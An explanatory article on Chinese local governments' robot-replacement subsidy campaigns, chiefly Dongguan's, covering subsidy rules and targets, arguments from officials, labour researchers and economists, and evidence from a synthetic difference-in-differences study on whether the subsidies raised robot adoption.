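# China's Robot Replacement Subsidies and Government-Driven Replacement of Workers by AI

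## What China's robot replacement campaigns were

A robot replacement campaign is a drive by a Chinese local government to get factories to replace manual work with machines. The Chinese name, *jiqi huanren* (机器换人), means "machines replace people", and officials used it for plans, funds and training courses. A campaign usually combined targets, such as a number of automation projects to finish by a certain year, with money. The money came mostly as purchase subsidies, which cover part of what a factory pays to buy or lease robots or automated equipment. Zhejiang, the coastal province south of Shanghai, took up the slogan around the end of 2012. Guangdong, the export province next to Hong Kong, followed, and by 2023 about a third of China's cities had introduced purchase subsidies.

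The central government set the direction, mainly through Made in China 2025, its 2015 strategy for upgrading manufacturing. Cities wrote the subsidy rules, so rates, caps and conditions varied.

The definition of a robot also varied. The International Federation of Robotics, the trade body whose counts most researchers use, defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that moves along several axes. Local officials subsidized a much wider range of automated equipment. Even their robot counts need careful interpretation. In late 2016, officials in Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong, put the number of industrial robots in local use at about 10,000, of which only about 2,000 had five or more axes.

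### Why the campaigns began

Dongguan lies between Guangzhou and Shenzhen and grew rich by assembling goods for export, often in plants owned by investors from Hong Kong and Taiwan. The global financial crisis hurt that business. A promotional feature on the city's high-tech zone in Science and Technology Daily (2015) presented robots as part of the local response. The recovery was patchy. China Daily (2015) reported that the city's economy grew by about 7.6 percent in 2014, against a target of about 9 percent.

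The Dongguan government gave its reasons in *“东莞制造 2025”规划* (2016), the local version of Made in China 2025. It wrote that factories had outdated equipment and that labour cost too much. It also described a squeeze from two sides, with rich countries trying to rebuild their manufacturing while developing countries with cheaper workers drew labour-intensive production away. In a separate policy paper, it complained that rising prices for labour, land and raw materials had made private investors less willing to put money into the real economy.

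Nearly all the press coverage of the time also mentions a labour shortage, a claim that deserves a little suspicion. Dongguan's vice mayor, He Yu, told China Daily (2016) that job seekers in the city got 1.2 offers each on average, which is a tight market but still one with workers available. Employers who say they cannot find workers usually mean that they cannot find them at the wage they are offering. The "shortage" and the rising wages were therefore largely the same complaint, and the higher costs that troubled factory owners were pay rises for migrant workers.

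Guangdong's provincial government made the largest announcement, a plan to spend 943 billion yuan (about 154 billion US dollars) over three years on replacing human labour with robots, according to He's South China Morning Post report, *US$154 billion rise of the robots planned for Pearl River Delta manufacturing*. Newspapers repeated the figure widely, but it was planned spending and can hardly have been subsidy money, since it comes to about one and a half times Dongguan's entire economic output in 2015.

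The Irish Times reported that Guangdong also wanted 1,950 factories to have replaced human labour with robots by 2017. If both numbers belong to the same programme, they imply some 480 million yuan per factory, while Dongguan's projects at the time averaged about 8 million. The 943 billion most likely included most of the investment in factory upgrading that the province hoped to see, with companies paying for nearly all of it. A provincial official said the government's share was 10 to 20 percent of the cost of a company's robot upgrades, according to a news item reposted by Kekenet, a Chinese site for learners of English.

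### Dongguan's plan of August 2014

Dongguan's campaign is a good one to study because the city published detailed rules. The founding document is the Dongguan government's *东莞市推进企业“机器换人”行动计划（2014－2016 年）* (2014), an action plan dated 4 August 2014. The plan aimed to replace the "demographic dividend", the growth that China had drawn from a large and cheap young workforce, with a "technology dividend". It listed its goals as fewer staff, more output, better quality and safety, in that order. It covered industries with repetitive, heavy or dangerous work, including electronics, food, textiles, clothing, furniture, footwear and chemicals.

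For 2016 the city set these targets:

- 1,000 to 1,500 completed replacement projects
- upgrading projects at more than half of its large industrial firms, the official class of firms with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan a year
- output per worker in those firms above 110,000 yuan, up from 80,000 yuan in 2013
- 60 percent of industrial investment going into equipment

The productivity target meant growth of about 11 percent a year for three years. A firm could meet it by producing more with the same number of workers or the same amount with fewer. A firm that held its output constant would have hit the target by cutting 27 percent of its workers.

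The main subsidy was a refund from the city for a percentage of the cost of machines that a factory had already bought with its own savings, a bank loan or a lease. This kept cities from paying for machines that never arrived, but it did little for owners who could not raise the purchase price.

The city used several other measures to address that gap. Instead of the refund, it could pay part of the interest on an equipment loan. It also piloted a scheme in which the government approved a project, a bank then lent against the approval, and the grant followed. Official approval was meant to make banks more willing to lend. Leasing could also help, because it spread the cost of a robot over years. The city encouraged leasing companies to take part and let leased equipment qualify for the refund.

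Companies that imported machines could receive a separate grant of 2 percent of the value on the customs declaration. Payments ranged from 10,000 yuan to 1 million yuan per company per year, so a company had to import at least 500,000 yuan of machines to qualify, and imports above 50 million yuan did not increase the grant. A 2 percent grant probably changed few purchasing decisions.

Some factory owners may have valued land more than the other incentives. Local governments in China work within quotas for construction land, so a growing factory cannot simply buy neighboring land. Dongguan promised major replacement projects with advanced technology and quick returns priority in its land quota, faster approvals and help with energy supply. For the biggest projects, the city was willing to negotiate terms case by case.

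Each year the city would also pick two or three industries for demonstration projects, run training courses and take managers round model factories. The propaganda department had to publicise companies that had cut staff and raised efficiency. Town governments had to report their projects to higher authorities, and the results counted in the yearly assessment of their industrial investment, so local officials had an incentive to find projects.

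On the same day, the Dongguan government issued a companion document, *关于加快推动工业机器人智能装备产业发展的实施意见* (2014). Dongguan wanted to make robots as well as use them. The document set a goal of 35 billion yuan of output from the local robot and smart equipment industry by 2016 and 70 billion by 2020, and officials promised to steer subsidised factories towards local suppliers. By the city's own later count, the industry produced about 26 billion yuan in 2015, about 9 billion short of the 2016 goal.

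By October 2015 Dongguan had 678 projects with funding of 5.54 billion yuan, according to official statistics reported in *Robotics industry to take off in Dongguan* (Zhang and Zhan, 2015). That was more than halfway to the minimum of 1,000 projects, with over a year left. The city then raised its target, aiming for 80 percent of its manufacturers to automate factory work by the end of 2018.

### One factory's application

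The action plan did not set the share of the cost that the main refund would cover. The city put those terms in separate fund rules, which were in effect from 14 August 2014 to the end of 2016, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 754/2014* (2014). The Dongguan government's *东莞市经济和信息化专项资金管理办法* (2017), issued that December, sets out every rate and step for the following round and keeps the replacement slogan and four aims of 2014.

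A furniture maker that spent 12 million yuan to automate its sanding and spraying would meet the first requirement, a minimum of 5 million yuan in equipment and technology. The subsidy rate would then depend on where each machine came from.

| Purchase | Cost (million yuan) | Highest rate | Largest grant (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots made in Dongguan | 7 | 25% | 1.75 |
| Other equipment made in Dongguan | 3 | 15% | 0.45 |
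| Equipment from elsewhere | 2 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Total | 12 | | 2.40 |

The company could get back as much as 2.4 million yuan, a fifth of its outlay. It would have received at most 1.2 million had it bought everything from outside Dongguan.

The subsidy for each project was also capped at 2 million yuan, or at 3 million if Dongguan-made equipment accounted for at least half of the spending and 5 million if Dongguan-made robots did. The 5 million yuan cap applies to the furniture maker but does not reduce its subsidy. For a company that buys only one kind of machine, each cap takes effect once a project exceeds 20 million yuan. Above that size the effective rate falls quickly. A company that spent 50 million yuan on equipment made outside Dongguan would get 2 million, or 4 percent.

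To collect the subsidy, the company applies through a city website, and the city's economic bureau checks the paperwork. Experts or a contractor then visit the plant to confirm that the machines are there and working, and an outside auditor verifies how much the company spent. The bureau draws up a list of recipients, consults other departments and publishes the list for seven days so anyone can object. The city government then approves the list, and the company signs a letter of commitment and receives the money. The company must keep reporting its operating data online afterwards.

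All the rates were maximums. If applications exceeded the budget, the bureau could lower the percentages, make companies compete, or pay until the money ran out and defer the remaining projects to the next year. So the furniture maker has to decide on a 12 million yuan purchase without knowing whether it will get 2.4 million back or half that, or when. A careful owner would count on much less than the full subsidy.

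More ambitious projects qualified for larger subsidies. A factory that linked its machines through data systems could claim 20 to 25 percent, and a model "smart factory" could claim up to 30 percent, capped at 8 million yuan, or 10 million if it used Chinese-developed equipment and control software. The basic subsidy changed over the years. In a February 2017 work plan, the Dongguan government promised a flat 10 percent, up to 2 million yuan, with no bonus for local machines. Its May 2021 rules again set a basic rate of up to 10 percent, with the same cap.

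### The spread across China

The best count of these schemes is in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* by Ma (2024), an economist at the London School of Economics. Ma searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and kept only city documents that mentioned robots or automation, set out a workable payment scheme and called the payment a subsidy. This left 244 policies issued between 2014 and 2023. The count excludes cities that only used the slogan in a plan, which may be why it starts later than the campaigns did.

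Two cities had robot subsidies in 2014. The number rose to 23 by 2016, 63 by 2020 and 93 by 2023, about 32 percent of all Chinese cities. The subsidies typically covered 5 to 30 percent of a robot's price or rental fee, with an average of about 17.5 percent, and roughly four in five covered more than 10 percent. Ma illustrates the average with an 8,000 dollar subsidy on a 40,000 dollar robot, but 17.5 percent would be 7,000 dollars. The 8,000 dollar figure matches the 20 percent rate used in the paper's simulations.

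The subsidies were widely available, at least on paper. About 85 percent of the policies set no condition on a company's size or qualifications, and only about 6 percent were for companies that the local government had picked. Dongguan was stricter than most, with a 5 million yuan minimum that would have excluded a small workshop from the basic grant.

Most of the policies favored local robot makers. About 43 percent paid only for locally made robots, and another 28 percent paid extra for them, so the purchase subsidy also supported the city's own robot industry. Experts whom He interviewed were already uneasy about this when Guangdong made its big announcement. They warned that many robot makers depended on government subsidies and could be in trouble once the money stopped.

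Ma also examined which cities adopted subsidies. Cities with more tax revenue, more large manufacturing firms, more vocational schools and more foreign investment were more likely to do so. The average wage made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with the official explanation about wages. Rising wages may still explain why the idea spread across the country in the 2010s, because they rose nearly everywhere. But a city's decision to subsidize robots seems to have depended more on whether it could afford the subsidies and had the factories to use the robots than on local wages.

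### Some basic economics

Most arguments about the campaigns rest on a few economic ideas. Economists often treat production as a collection of tasks, such as cutting, welding, polishing and packing. A factory automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a worker, so subsidizing machines leads factories to automate more tasks. Suppose a 40,000-dollar robot saves 10,000 dollars a year in wages and pays for itself in four years. A 7,000-dollar subsidy shortens that to about three years and four months. Some owners will buy the robot only with the subsidy, while others would have bought it anyway and keep the 7,000 dollars.

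The effect on jobs depends on sales. Suppose the furniture maker has 100 workers who each produce 80,000 yuan of output a year, Dongguan's average in 2013, and robots take over the work of 30 of them. If sales stay the same, those 30 jobs are lost. But each chair now costs less to make, so the company can cut its price and sell more, which creates work in the tasks that people still do. It would have to sell 43 percent more chairs before it needed 100 workers again, a large increase that a successful exporter might manage. The company may also take the extra orders from a rival in the same city, which then lays off workers. Employment at the company that bought the robots can therefore stay stable while the city loses jobs.

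The same example shows the difference between two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per worker. With 70 people making the same 8 million yuan of goods, it rises from 80,000 to about 114,000 yuan, past the city's target. Total factor productivity, or TFP, compares output with all inputs together, machines as well as people. If labour and capital carry equal weight and the factory's stock of equipment grew by 43 percent, the extra capital offsets the saving in labour and TFP does not change. Output per worker nearly always rises when a government pays companies to buy machines, so a campaign that chooses it as a target can look successful even if TFP has not improved.

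Difference-in-differences estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes in places with and without the policy. Suppose the number of robots in a city goes from 1,000 to 3,000 after it introduces a subsidy, while a similar city with no subsidy goes from 1,000 to 2,200 over the same years. The second city's increase of 1,200 is an estimate of the growth that would have happened anyway, so the subsidy's estimated effect is the other 800 robots of the first city's 2,000 increase.

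The estimate is reliable only if both cities would have grown alike without the subsidy. Researchers can check whether the two grew at similar rates before it began, but this is only partial evidence. The cities that paid for robots had more money in their budgets and more big factories than those that did not, so they might well have grown faster anyway.

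## Three views of what the campaigns achieved

City officials, state media and many factory owners describe the campaigns as a successful upgrade, in which machines took jobs that nobody wanted and the factories stayed in China. Labour researchers who interviewed workers in the same region say that companies collected the subsidy while the people whose work the machines took over got nothing. Some economists and industry analysts think governments spent the money badly, on machines that rising wages already made worth buying.

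### Successful upgrading

The official case begins with demography. Peng Zhang ran a project to replace workers with robots in Shunde, a manufacturing district of 2.4 million people in Guangdong. In a New York Times interview, summarized in Robohub's *Video describes accelerating robot deployment in China* (2015), Zhang blamed the one-child policy for a collapse in births. Half of Shunde's residents were migrants from other provinces, and Zhang did not think their number could keep growing. On this reasoning, robots take no one's job because they fill positions that would otherwise stay vacant.

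Qu Suoling, who chaired an association of Taiwan-funded companies in Dongguan, said labour costs were growing by roughly 20 percent a year, according to Shine's *Factories turn to robots amid labor woes*. The argument for automation is strongest when automation is compared with the likely alternative. A plant with thin margins that cannot hire at the old wage or afford a higher one may move to Vietnam or close, so a town that keeps the factory with half its staff is better off than one that loses every job there.

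According to some reports, at least 4,000 factories closed or left Dongguan in 2015. The mayor, Yuan Baocheng, insisted that only 500 had closed (Xu, 2016, *Dongguan's mayor insists 'world's factory' will hit its 8 percent growth target*). He had good reason to prefer the low figure because he was defending a growth target, but if accurate, it weakens the claim that the city had to automate or lose its industry.

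The showcase was Everwin Precision Technology, which makes phone parts in Dongguan. China Daily's *Dongguan emerges robotics trailblazer* (2016) reported that 650 people had polished phone cases there along ten conveyor belts a year before its reporter visited. By the time of the visit, 60 robot arms did the work in the room next door and 30 employees supervised them. The chairman, Chen Qixing, told the newspaper that substandard products had fallen from 25 percent of output to 5 percent.

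In a 2021 reply to a member of the city's political advisory body, the Dongguan Bureau of Industry and Information Technology listed four local companies, including Everwin, that had completed national demonstration projects in smart manufacturing. On average, their production efficiency had risen by 137 percent, their operating costs had fallen by 29 percent and their defect rate by 44 percent. These results are impressive, but they come from four factories that officials had chosen as models, and they don't show what happened to the former staff.

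Officials and owners say that most workers kept a job. Vice mayor He Yu cited a survey in which only about 20 percent of automating manufacturers had laid anyone off, while some of the others had hired. Shen Kaikai, who employs about 250 people in Zhejiang making parts for diesel generators, described his approach in ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China’s Push for Automation*. If a job that took ten people now takes five, he trains the other five for different work or opens a new production line with them. He said this works because his automation is slow, limited by his budget and small in scope, and he accepted that a faster change might turn out differently.

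Larger companies offered similar examples and spent more money on them. Workers' Daily (2021), the newspaper of China's official trade union federation, reported that the machinery maker Sunward involved skilled workers made surplus by automation in designing and testing each new line, so that they could run it afterwards. Sunward's workforce had grown from about 2,000 to more than 4,000 in five years. Sany, another machinery maker, set aside over 80 million yuan to reward employees who passed tests in robot programming. The scheme covered about 2,560 people, an average of some 31,000 yuan each. Sunward's growth makes it a flattering example, since a company that doubles its staff can easily find new jobs for workers displaced by automation.

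### From "workerless factory" to "robots create jobs"

Officials did not always sell the campaigns this way. In 2014 Dongguan put "fewer staff" first among its goals, and a year later the national press celebrated the city's first "workerless factory" (*wuren gongchang*), a maker of phone modules where one robot could supposedly replace up to eight workers. Yu Huang, a Hong Kong researcher who began fieldwork in Guangdong in late 2015, traces what happened next in *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*

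In 2016 news spread that Foxconn, the electronics assembler, had cut 60,000 jobs in Kunshan, a city near Shanghai. According to ChinaFile, later reports attributed much of the decline to low pay and young people's dislike of factory life, but the news had already caused alarm. Other journalists warned of possible mass unemployment. Xing Lijian, a commentator in a Beijing newspaper, attributed a more cynical motive to the campaigns, arguing that a city spends less on schools, health care and housing for migrants when they leave, and that nobody requires it to retrain them.

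The press then tried to reassure readers by bringing up the "Luddite fallacy", the mistaken belief that new machines must raise overall unemployment. Many articles said that every robot created 3.6 new jobs, citing the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry and is not a neutral source. Others reported that AI in England had destroyed 800,000 low-end jobs and created 3.5 million.

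Official documents also changed, but not consistently. In its February 2017 work plan, the Dongguan government replaced the phrase "machines replace humans" with "intelligent manufacturing". But it kept the 2014 goals for industries such as clothing, toys and furniture, and its payment rules that December still used the old slogan. In 2018 Zhejiang's provincial government credited the replacement drive with raising the quality and efficiency of its industry and moved on to "intelligent" renovation, with a target of 150,000 industrial robots in use by 2022.

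Xinhua's *The world's factory replaces men with machines* (2017) shows the new tone. Despite its blunt headline and its report that Dongguan's machines had "freed" 200,000 line workers, the article focuses on Yang Jitian, a new graduate who types codes into a machine in a dust-free workshop kept at 24 degrees. By 2021 Workers' Daily was assuring readers that smart factories were not meant to weed out employees. In January 2026 the newspaper reported that efficiency at an air-conditioner factory had risen by 200 percent, then described workers' new roles. In the People's Daily, Zhi (2025) began *Will AI replace human jobs?* by calling the worry nothing new.

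Huang thinks the change of language was meant to play down job losses. The timing fits, since the reassurance grew after the bad press. But this motive cannot be the whole explanation, because Dongguan's vice mayor was already telling reporters in March 2016, two months before the Foxconn story broke, that workers would be fine. Officials had both messages from early on and used the reassuring one more as the other became awkward. Huang relies on individual articles, not a count of coverage, so the account shows the direction of the change better than its size.

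### Workers bore the cost

Huang's main evidence comes from visits to eight Dongguan companies that used robots and four that supplied them, and from interviews with workers, managers and officials. Huang did this research with Naubahar Sharif, a social scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The city had subsidized half of the robot users, according to their policy brief, *Upgrading the Workshop of the World*.

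The workers' most pointed complaint was that the city paid the companies and gave nothing to the people the machines displaced. A group of workers asked Huang why when he presented early findings to them at the end of 2015. *Replacing Humans with Machines*, a later essay, reports the answer an official gave him. People petitioned the government about unpaid wages and bosses who had run away, the official said, but he had never heard of a petition about replacement by machines. In Huang and Sharif (2017), *From ‘Labour Dividend’ to ‘Robot Dividend’*, the same official adds that workers could only rely on themselves to learn new technology.

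The rules support the workers' account. Dongguan's 2014 action plan offered help to companies but no payment, job placement or retraining to the workers the machines would replace.

Huang attributes the silence partly to the many workers who left without being dismissed. Overtime made up about two-thirds of a typical Dongguan factory worker's pay. Around 2015 the monthly minimum wage was 1,510 yuan and the average manufacturing wage was 4,062, so an employer who stopped offering overtime could cut a worker's income by more than 60 percent without breaking a contract. Most workers in that position quit. They were owed no severance, whereas a dismissed worker with four years' service would have been owed four months' salary, around 16,000 yuan.

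Some employers reduced their workforce without cutting overtime. The manager of a helmet factory told Huang and Sharif that his moulding department had shrunk from 240 people to 120 since 2010 and that he had never asked anyone to leave. Staff turnover had run at 100 to 150 percent a year, so he stopped hiring, which he called natural selection. Migrants who leave this way may go back to their home province or to a factory in the next town, and no record connects their departure to a robot.

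The researchers' other major claim is that automation reduced the skill needed for manual work. At the helmet factory, a novice used to need six months to learn to cut the ventilation holes in a bicycle helmet by hand, but could learn to run the robot that cuts them in three days. Hand cutters made about 15 pieces an hour and earned 5,000 yuan a month, while robot operators made 40 and earned 4,000. If both worked the same hours, the factory's wage cost per piece fell by 70 percent.

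Factory owners wanted to automate skilled work because skilled workers were expensive and hard to replace. At a Dongguan door factory, workers on the veneer press earned about 6,000 yuan a month on piece rates. A new semi-automatic press raised that to more than 8,000 in the first month. The owner then began recruiting younger workers at 3,000. The head of the unit led a strike, which ended after about two hours when the owner offered to settle the wages of anyone who wanted to quit. Most of the veterans were in their forties and doubted they would find other work, so they went back. The owner fined each of them 100 yuan and automated the painting and cutting as well.

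Training could have softened this, but only one of the eight companies invested in it. Its owner, Zhou, made high-precision metal parts and set up an apprenticeship in which workers learned to adjust the machines and eventually to help design the production process. "Machinery is something everybody can buy," he told Huang. The other owners had little reason to train people who would probably be gone within a year. Eight companies are too few to show how common such training was. Huang and Sharif did not pick them at random, and even a random sample with this result would be compatible with nearly half of all such firms training their workers.

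Workers could pay for courses themselves. A Dongguan programme that Huang visited in 2016 charged 6,000 yuan for a basic robotics course and 15,800 for an advanced one. Most of the students already knew electrical work or machine maintenance. One, an engineer, had quit a 7,000-yuan-a-month job to attend. Research that Huang cites found that automating firms gave managers an average of 32 days of training, technicians 26 and ordinary workers nine. Fewer than half of the people eligible for Sany's rewards, which look generous by comparison, were robot operators.

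Huang also cites a survey in which the share of the region's migrant workers who had risen to technician or manager fell from about 25 percent in 2010 to 13 percent in 2013. That decline came before Dongguan's campaign began, so it is better evidence that workers already had poor chances of promotion than of any effect of the subsidies.

The sociologists Xu and Ye looked more closely at power on the shop floor in *技术升级劳动降级？* ("Does Upgrading Technology Downgrade Labour?"). They studied three factories in Guangdong that made car-seat frames, air conditioners and office chairs, and in August 2018 they worked on the lines at two of them. On a manual line, people could slow down when tired, set unfinished pieces aside or help a neighbour. Robots run on a fixed cycle, so the people who load and unload them have to keep to that pace, and these workers often stand too far apart to help each other.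 Xu and Ye conclude that robots took over the skilled movements and set the pace, leaving workers with easier tasks and much less leverage. At the chair factory, a few older workers deliberately damaged cartons so that the packing robot would fail to recognize them and stop, and managers gradually replaced these workers.

The air-conditioner factory is the most damaging case for the upgrading story because Xu and Ye could check its managers' claims. Sixth Tone's *Can Workers Hack It on China’s Automated Factory Lines?* (2020), a first-person account evidently drawn from the same fieldwork, describes an earlier official visit during which managers said they picked the best workers for the automated line, required vocational schooling and paid double. The researchers later found students on summer jobs and people with under three months' experience on the line, doing simple repetitive tasks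 for the same pay as everyone else.

The evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests. Huang and the two sociologists almost certainly describe the same factory. Both accounts concern a Japanese-owned car-seat plant in Guangzhou where the workforce fell from about 1,000 to 700 and managers tried to abolish the welders' 350-yuan monthly skill allowance. In both, the union negotiated for a year and saved 120 yuan of the allowance for welders who had become general operators because of the robots. Most of the other cases come from a few towns in Guangdong, and the researchers had no similar factories without robots to compare them with.

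They also describe some benefits of automation. Sharif and Huang report cleaner, safer workshops, and one factory that cut each line from 20 people to three moved the displaced workers to quality control. Huang and others want workers to get a larger share of the gains. A Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung report to which Huang and Xu contributed goes further, arguing that low wages and poor vocational training hold back productivity and that collective bargaining is the main remedy.

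### Poorly aimed money

These critics think many of the subsidized factories would have bought the machines anyway. Dongguan's authorities expected companies to recover the cost of replacing workers in about two years, according to Shine. A subsidy of 15 percent, the top rate at the time, shortens a two-year payback by less than four months. Few owners seem likely to reject an investment that pays for itself in 24 months but accept one that takes about 20.

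The best interview evidence for this view comes from two of the labour researchers, Sharif and Huang. *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the world"* (2019) concludes that factories automated mainly because competition pressed them to cut staff, raise output and improve quality, and that Dongguan's subsidies played only a minor role. The city's totals support this. By January 2016, 1,032 companies had applied for subsidies and were spending more than 10 billion yuan of their own on automation. The city had budgeted 200 million yuan a year for three years, a total of about 6 percent of that spending.

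Shen, the generator-parts maker, uses machines that cost 50,000 yuan each, and an imported replacement would cost 4 million. His local government's support would cover less than 1 percent of the upgrade, and he would still be selling the same product afterwards. The subsidies may therefore have rewarded companies that had already decided to buy but been far too small to persuade the others.

The critics also object to which firms qualified. Dongguan aimed its 2014 plan at large industrial firms, and the 2017 work plan offered the highest rates to factories that were already highly automated. The 2017 plan also offered selected promising companies extra help with finance, land and recruitment. Ma found that most other cities set no such conditions, but a subsidy that pays a percentage of spending still gives the most money to the firms that can spend the most. Ma asks how this affects productivity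 across the economy and the gap between strong and weak firms.

*Upgrading China through Automation* (Lei, 2022), a study of electronics makers in Guangdong, found that most overstated what robots could do in order to get government benefits. Than (2021), summarizing the study's 92 interviews, reports that managers described companies gaming the subsidy system. Some factories had installed extra robots for the subsidy and then found that the machines could not handle delicate phone assembly. If many did the same, part of the subsidy money went to equipment that added little, which is worse than paying for robots that factories would have bought anyway.

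Robot makers received several kinds of support. Under the 2017 plan, the supplier that designed a smart factory's system could claim up to 8 percent of the project's equipment and technology costs. Equipment makers could receive up to 10 million yuan a year for selling newly developed machines. Analysts had warned in 2015 about dependence on this kind of support. Dongguan counted about 400 robot companies that year, and in 2021 the city's industry bureau counted 70 that developed industrial robots or built robot equipment. Many may have failed as support shrank, but the 2015 count probably used a much looser definition, so the drop alone is weak evidence of failures.

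Not all economists dismiss the policy. Hongbin Li of Stanford, who helped create a large survey of Chinese manufacturers, lists government policy alongside labour costs and ageing as a force behind automation, according to *Robot Inc.*, a summary from his institute, SIEPR. A defender could add that neighbouring factories learned from the early projects what robots could do. In that case the subsidy may have led companies that never received it to buy robots, and asking recipients about their motives would miss this effect.

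### Where the views meet and where they part

The three views are largely compatible, and all three groups could cite the helmet maker. It spent 4.5 million yuan on an upgrade that reduced its workforce from 93 to 36, presumably in the part of the plant that it automated. Defects fell, which is the upgrade that officials wanted, but skilled cutters faced lower pay. At a labour cost of about 50,000 yuan per worker per year, cutting 57 jobs saved the company roughly 2.85 million yuan annually, so the machines would have paid for themselves in about 19 months without a subsidy.

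"No layoffs" and "half the jobs disappeared" can both be true, as the manager with the hiring freeze showed. Huang and Sharif (2017) also concede the strongest official argument, that robots may be a lesser evil than a factory closing or moving to Southeast Asia. The remaining disagreement is partly about fairness, which data can't settle, but four parts of it are factual.

1. Did the subsidies cause factories to buy robots? Officials credit the campaigns, while the critics and most of the labour researchers' interviews credit wages and competition.
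2. How many workers did the machines replace? Xinhua and Huang use almost the same Dongguan total, about 200,000, and disagree over whether to call those people freed or redundant. The managers in Lei's study blamed the falling demand for labour in Guangdong on production lines moving to countries such as Vietnam.
3. What happened to the workers and to local employment? Vice mayor He Yu said that people who lost their jobs could easily find others. Huang expects many to end up in less secure service work or back in the countryside.
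4. Did productivity rise? Sharif and Huang write that the helmet maker doubled its productivity. If they mean output per worker, 36 people made about a quarter less than 93 had made before. If they mean total output, each worker produced about five times as much.

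## Whether the subsidies caused factories to buy robots

By January 2017 Dongguan was reporting about 76,000 machines and nearly 2,700 funded projects, almost twice the top of its target range for projects. China's annual installations of industrial robots also rose, from about 69,000 in 2015 to 290,000 in 2022, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) series that Ma reproduces. The newest count, in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), is 354,000 for 2025, or 59 percent of the world total.

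The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credited the national robotics strategy that China began ten years earlier, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The dates fit that explanation only loosely, because the boom was well under way before most cities offered subsidies. Annual installations grew by about 36 percent a year between 2010 and 2015, when hardly any cities had purchase subsidies, and by about 23 percent a year between 2015 and 2022, while the subsidies spread. The slowdown doesn't show that the subsidies failed, since growth usually slows as a market gets bigger.

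Robot installations fell from 156,000 in 2017 to 140,000 in 2019, although the number of subsidising cities nearly tripled between 2016 and 2020. In 2025, car makers installed 38 percent more robots than the year before, and metal and machinery firms installed 44 percent more. Swings of that size look more like responses to changes in firms' orders than to subsidies that many cities had offered for years.

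### What the counts include

Dongguan's 76,000 machines cannot all have been robots, because they would have made up 46 percent of the roughly 165,000 industrial robots that China installed in 2015 and 2016 combined. Officials counted about 10,000 robots in the city, which would be only 13 percent of the machines even if all of them had come through funded projects. Most of the rest were probably other automated equipment, such as presses, conveyors and packing machines.

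A packing machine replaces packers whether or not it has enough axes to count as a robot. But Dongguan's machine count is a poor measure of robot adoption and is not comparable with the IFR's figures.

The problem with robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is that published figures for China vary widely. Ma gives 392 for 2022, and Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* gives 470, ahead of Germany and Japan. More recently, The Robot Report, a trade news site, gave 166, behind the United States.

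China's robot stock grew while its reported density fell from 470 robots per 10,000 workers to 166. About 1.76 million robots were in use in 2023, and IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) puts the 2024 total at 2.03 million. Dividing these totals by the densities implies a workforce of around 40 million for the first figure and about 122 million for the second, so the higher density almost certainly left out most of China's factory workers. The central government's target of 500 robots per 10,000 workers by 2025 looked close when the reported density was 470, but is far above 166.

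### Comparing cities with and without subsidies

Ma's study comes closest to a direct test. Ma used the 244 city policies to find the year each city first offered a purchase subsidy. By 2020, 63 cities had done so, and the other 219 cities in the sample served as the comparison group.

Subsidising cities averaged 483 robotics patent applications and 26 new robot makers, while the 219 comparison cities averaged 67 and fewer than three. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate would weight the comparison cities equally, although most had little in common with a city like Dongguan.

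Ma therefore used *synthetic* difference-in-differences, which compares the subsidising cities with a weighted mix of unsubsidised cities, chosen so that its trend before the subsidy runs parallel to theirs. Suppose robotics patents in a subsidising city were rising by 20 a year, while one comparison city gained 10 a year and another gained 30. An equal blend of the two gained 20. If the subsidising city gains 35 a year after the subsidy and the blend gains 22, the estimated effect is 13 patents a year. The method also gives more weight to the earlier years that best resemble the later ones. Ma ran the comparison separately for each group of cities that started subsidies in the same year, then averaged the results.

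| Outcome in subsidising cities | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics patent applications | +13.6% | +1% to +26% |
| New robot makers | +29.5% | +12% to +47% |
| New manufacturing firms of all kinds | −14.0% | −25% to −3% |
| Number of large industrial firms | +1.5% | −3% to +6% |
| Large firms' assets | +6.4% | +3% to +10% |
| Large firms' turnover | +7.8% | +1% to +15% |
| Large firms' employment | +5.8% | +1% to +11% |

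The ranges are calculated from Ma's standard errors. The percentages are approximations that are accurate for small effects, and an exact conversion would put the increase in new robot makers nearer 34 percent. Ma's text gives 29.5 percent as the figure for machinery firms, but in the results that is the figure for manufacturing as a whole, and the machinery figure is 43.2 percent.

Most of the effects grew over time. Robotics patents were about 7 percent higher in the year a city introduced its subsidy and about 50 percent higher three years later. The number of new manufacturing firms was 8 percent lower at first and roughly 70 percent lower after five years, a very large effect for a subsidy for buying robots.

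None of these outcomes measures robot purchases. Ma had no count of robots by city and instead inferred purchases from the growth of local robot makers. Most of the policies favoured local robots, so any extra demand should have gone to those makers.

A purchase subsidy can help local robot makers without increasing the number of robots in factories, because a factory that would have bought a Japanese robot may use the subsidy to buy a local one instead. Cities also supported robot makers directly. Dongguan launched its purchase subsidy and its industrial plan for robot makers on the same day, so a study that uses that date to estimate the subsidy's effect would also pick up the effects of the plan.

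Ma found about 50 percent more new robot makers in the year a subsidy began, but such an immediate jump is also suspicious. Ma identified robot makers by the words "industrial robot" in a company's registered business, and registering a company under a fashionable label is quicker than setting up a robot factory. Dongguan's early tally of 400 robot companies probably also included some that were robot makers only in name.

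The other weakness is that richer and more industrial cities adopted subsidies first. Ma responds that robotics patents in early- and late-adopting cities followed parallel trends before 2014 and then diverged. Ma also found no significant effect on patents in general or on new service businesses, so the subsidies were not just a sign of general growth in the cities that adopted them.

These checks would not detect a boom confined to robotics. Made in China 2025 made robots a national priority in 2015, and cities with electronics and machinery plants were best placed to respond, with or without a subsidy. Robotics patents would then have risen fastest in the cities that also happened to adopt subsidies. In a simpler version of Ma's comparison, the subsidising cities already looked somewhat different four or five years before their subsidies began.

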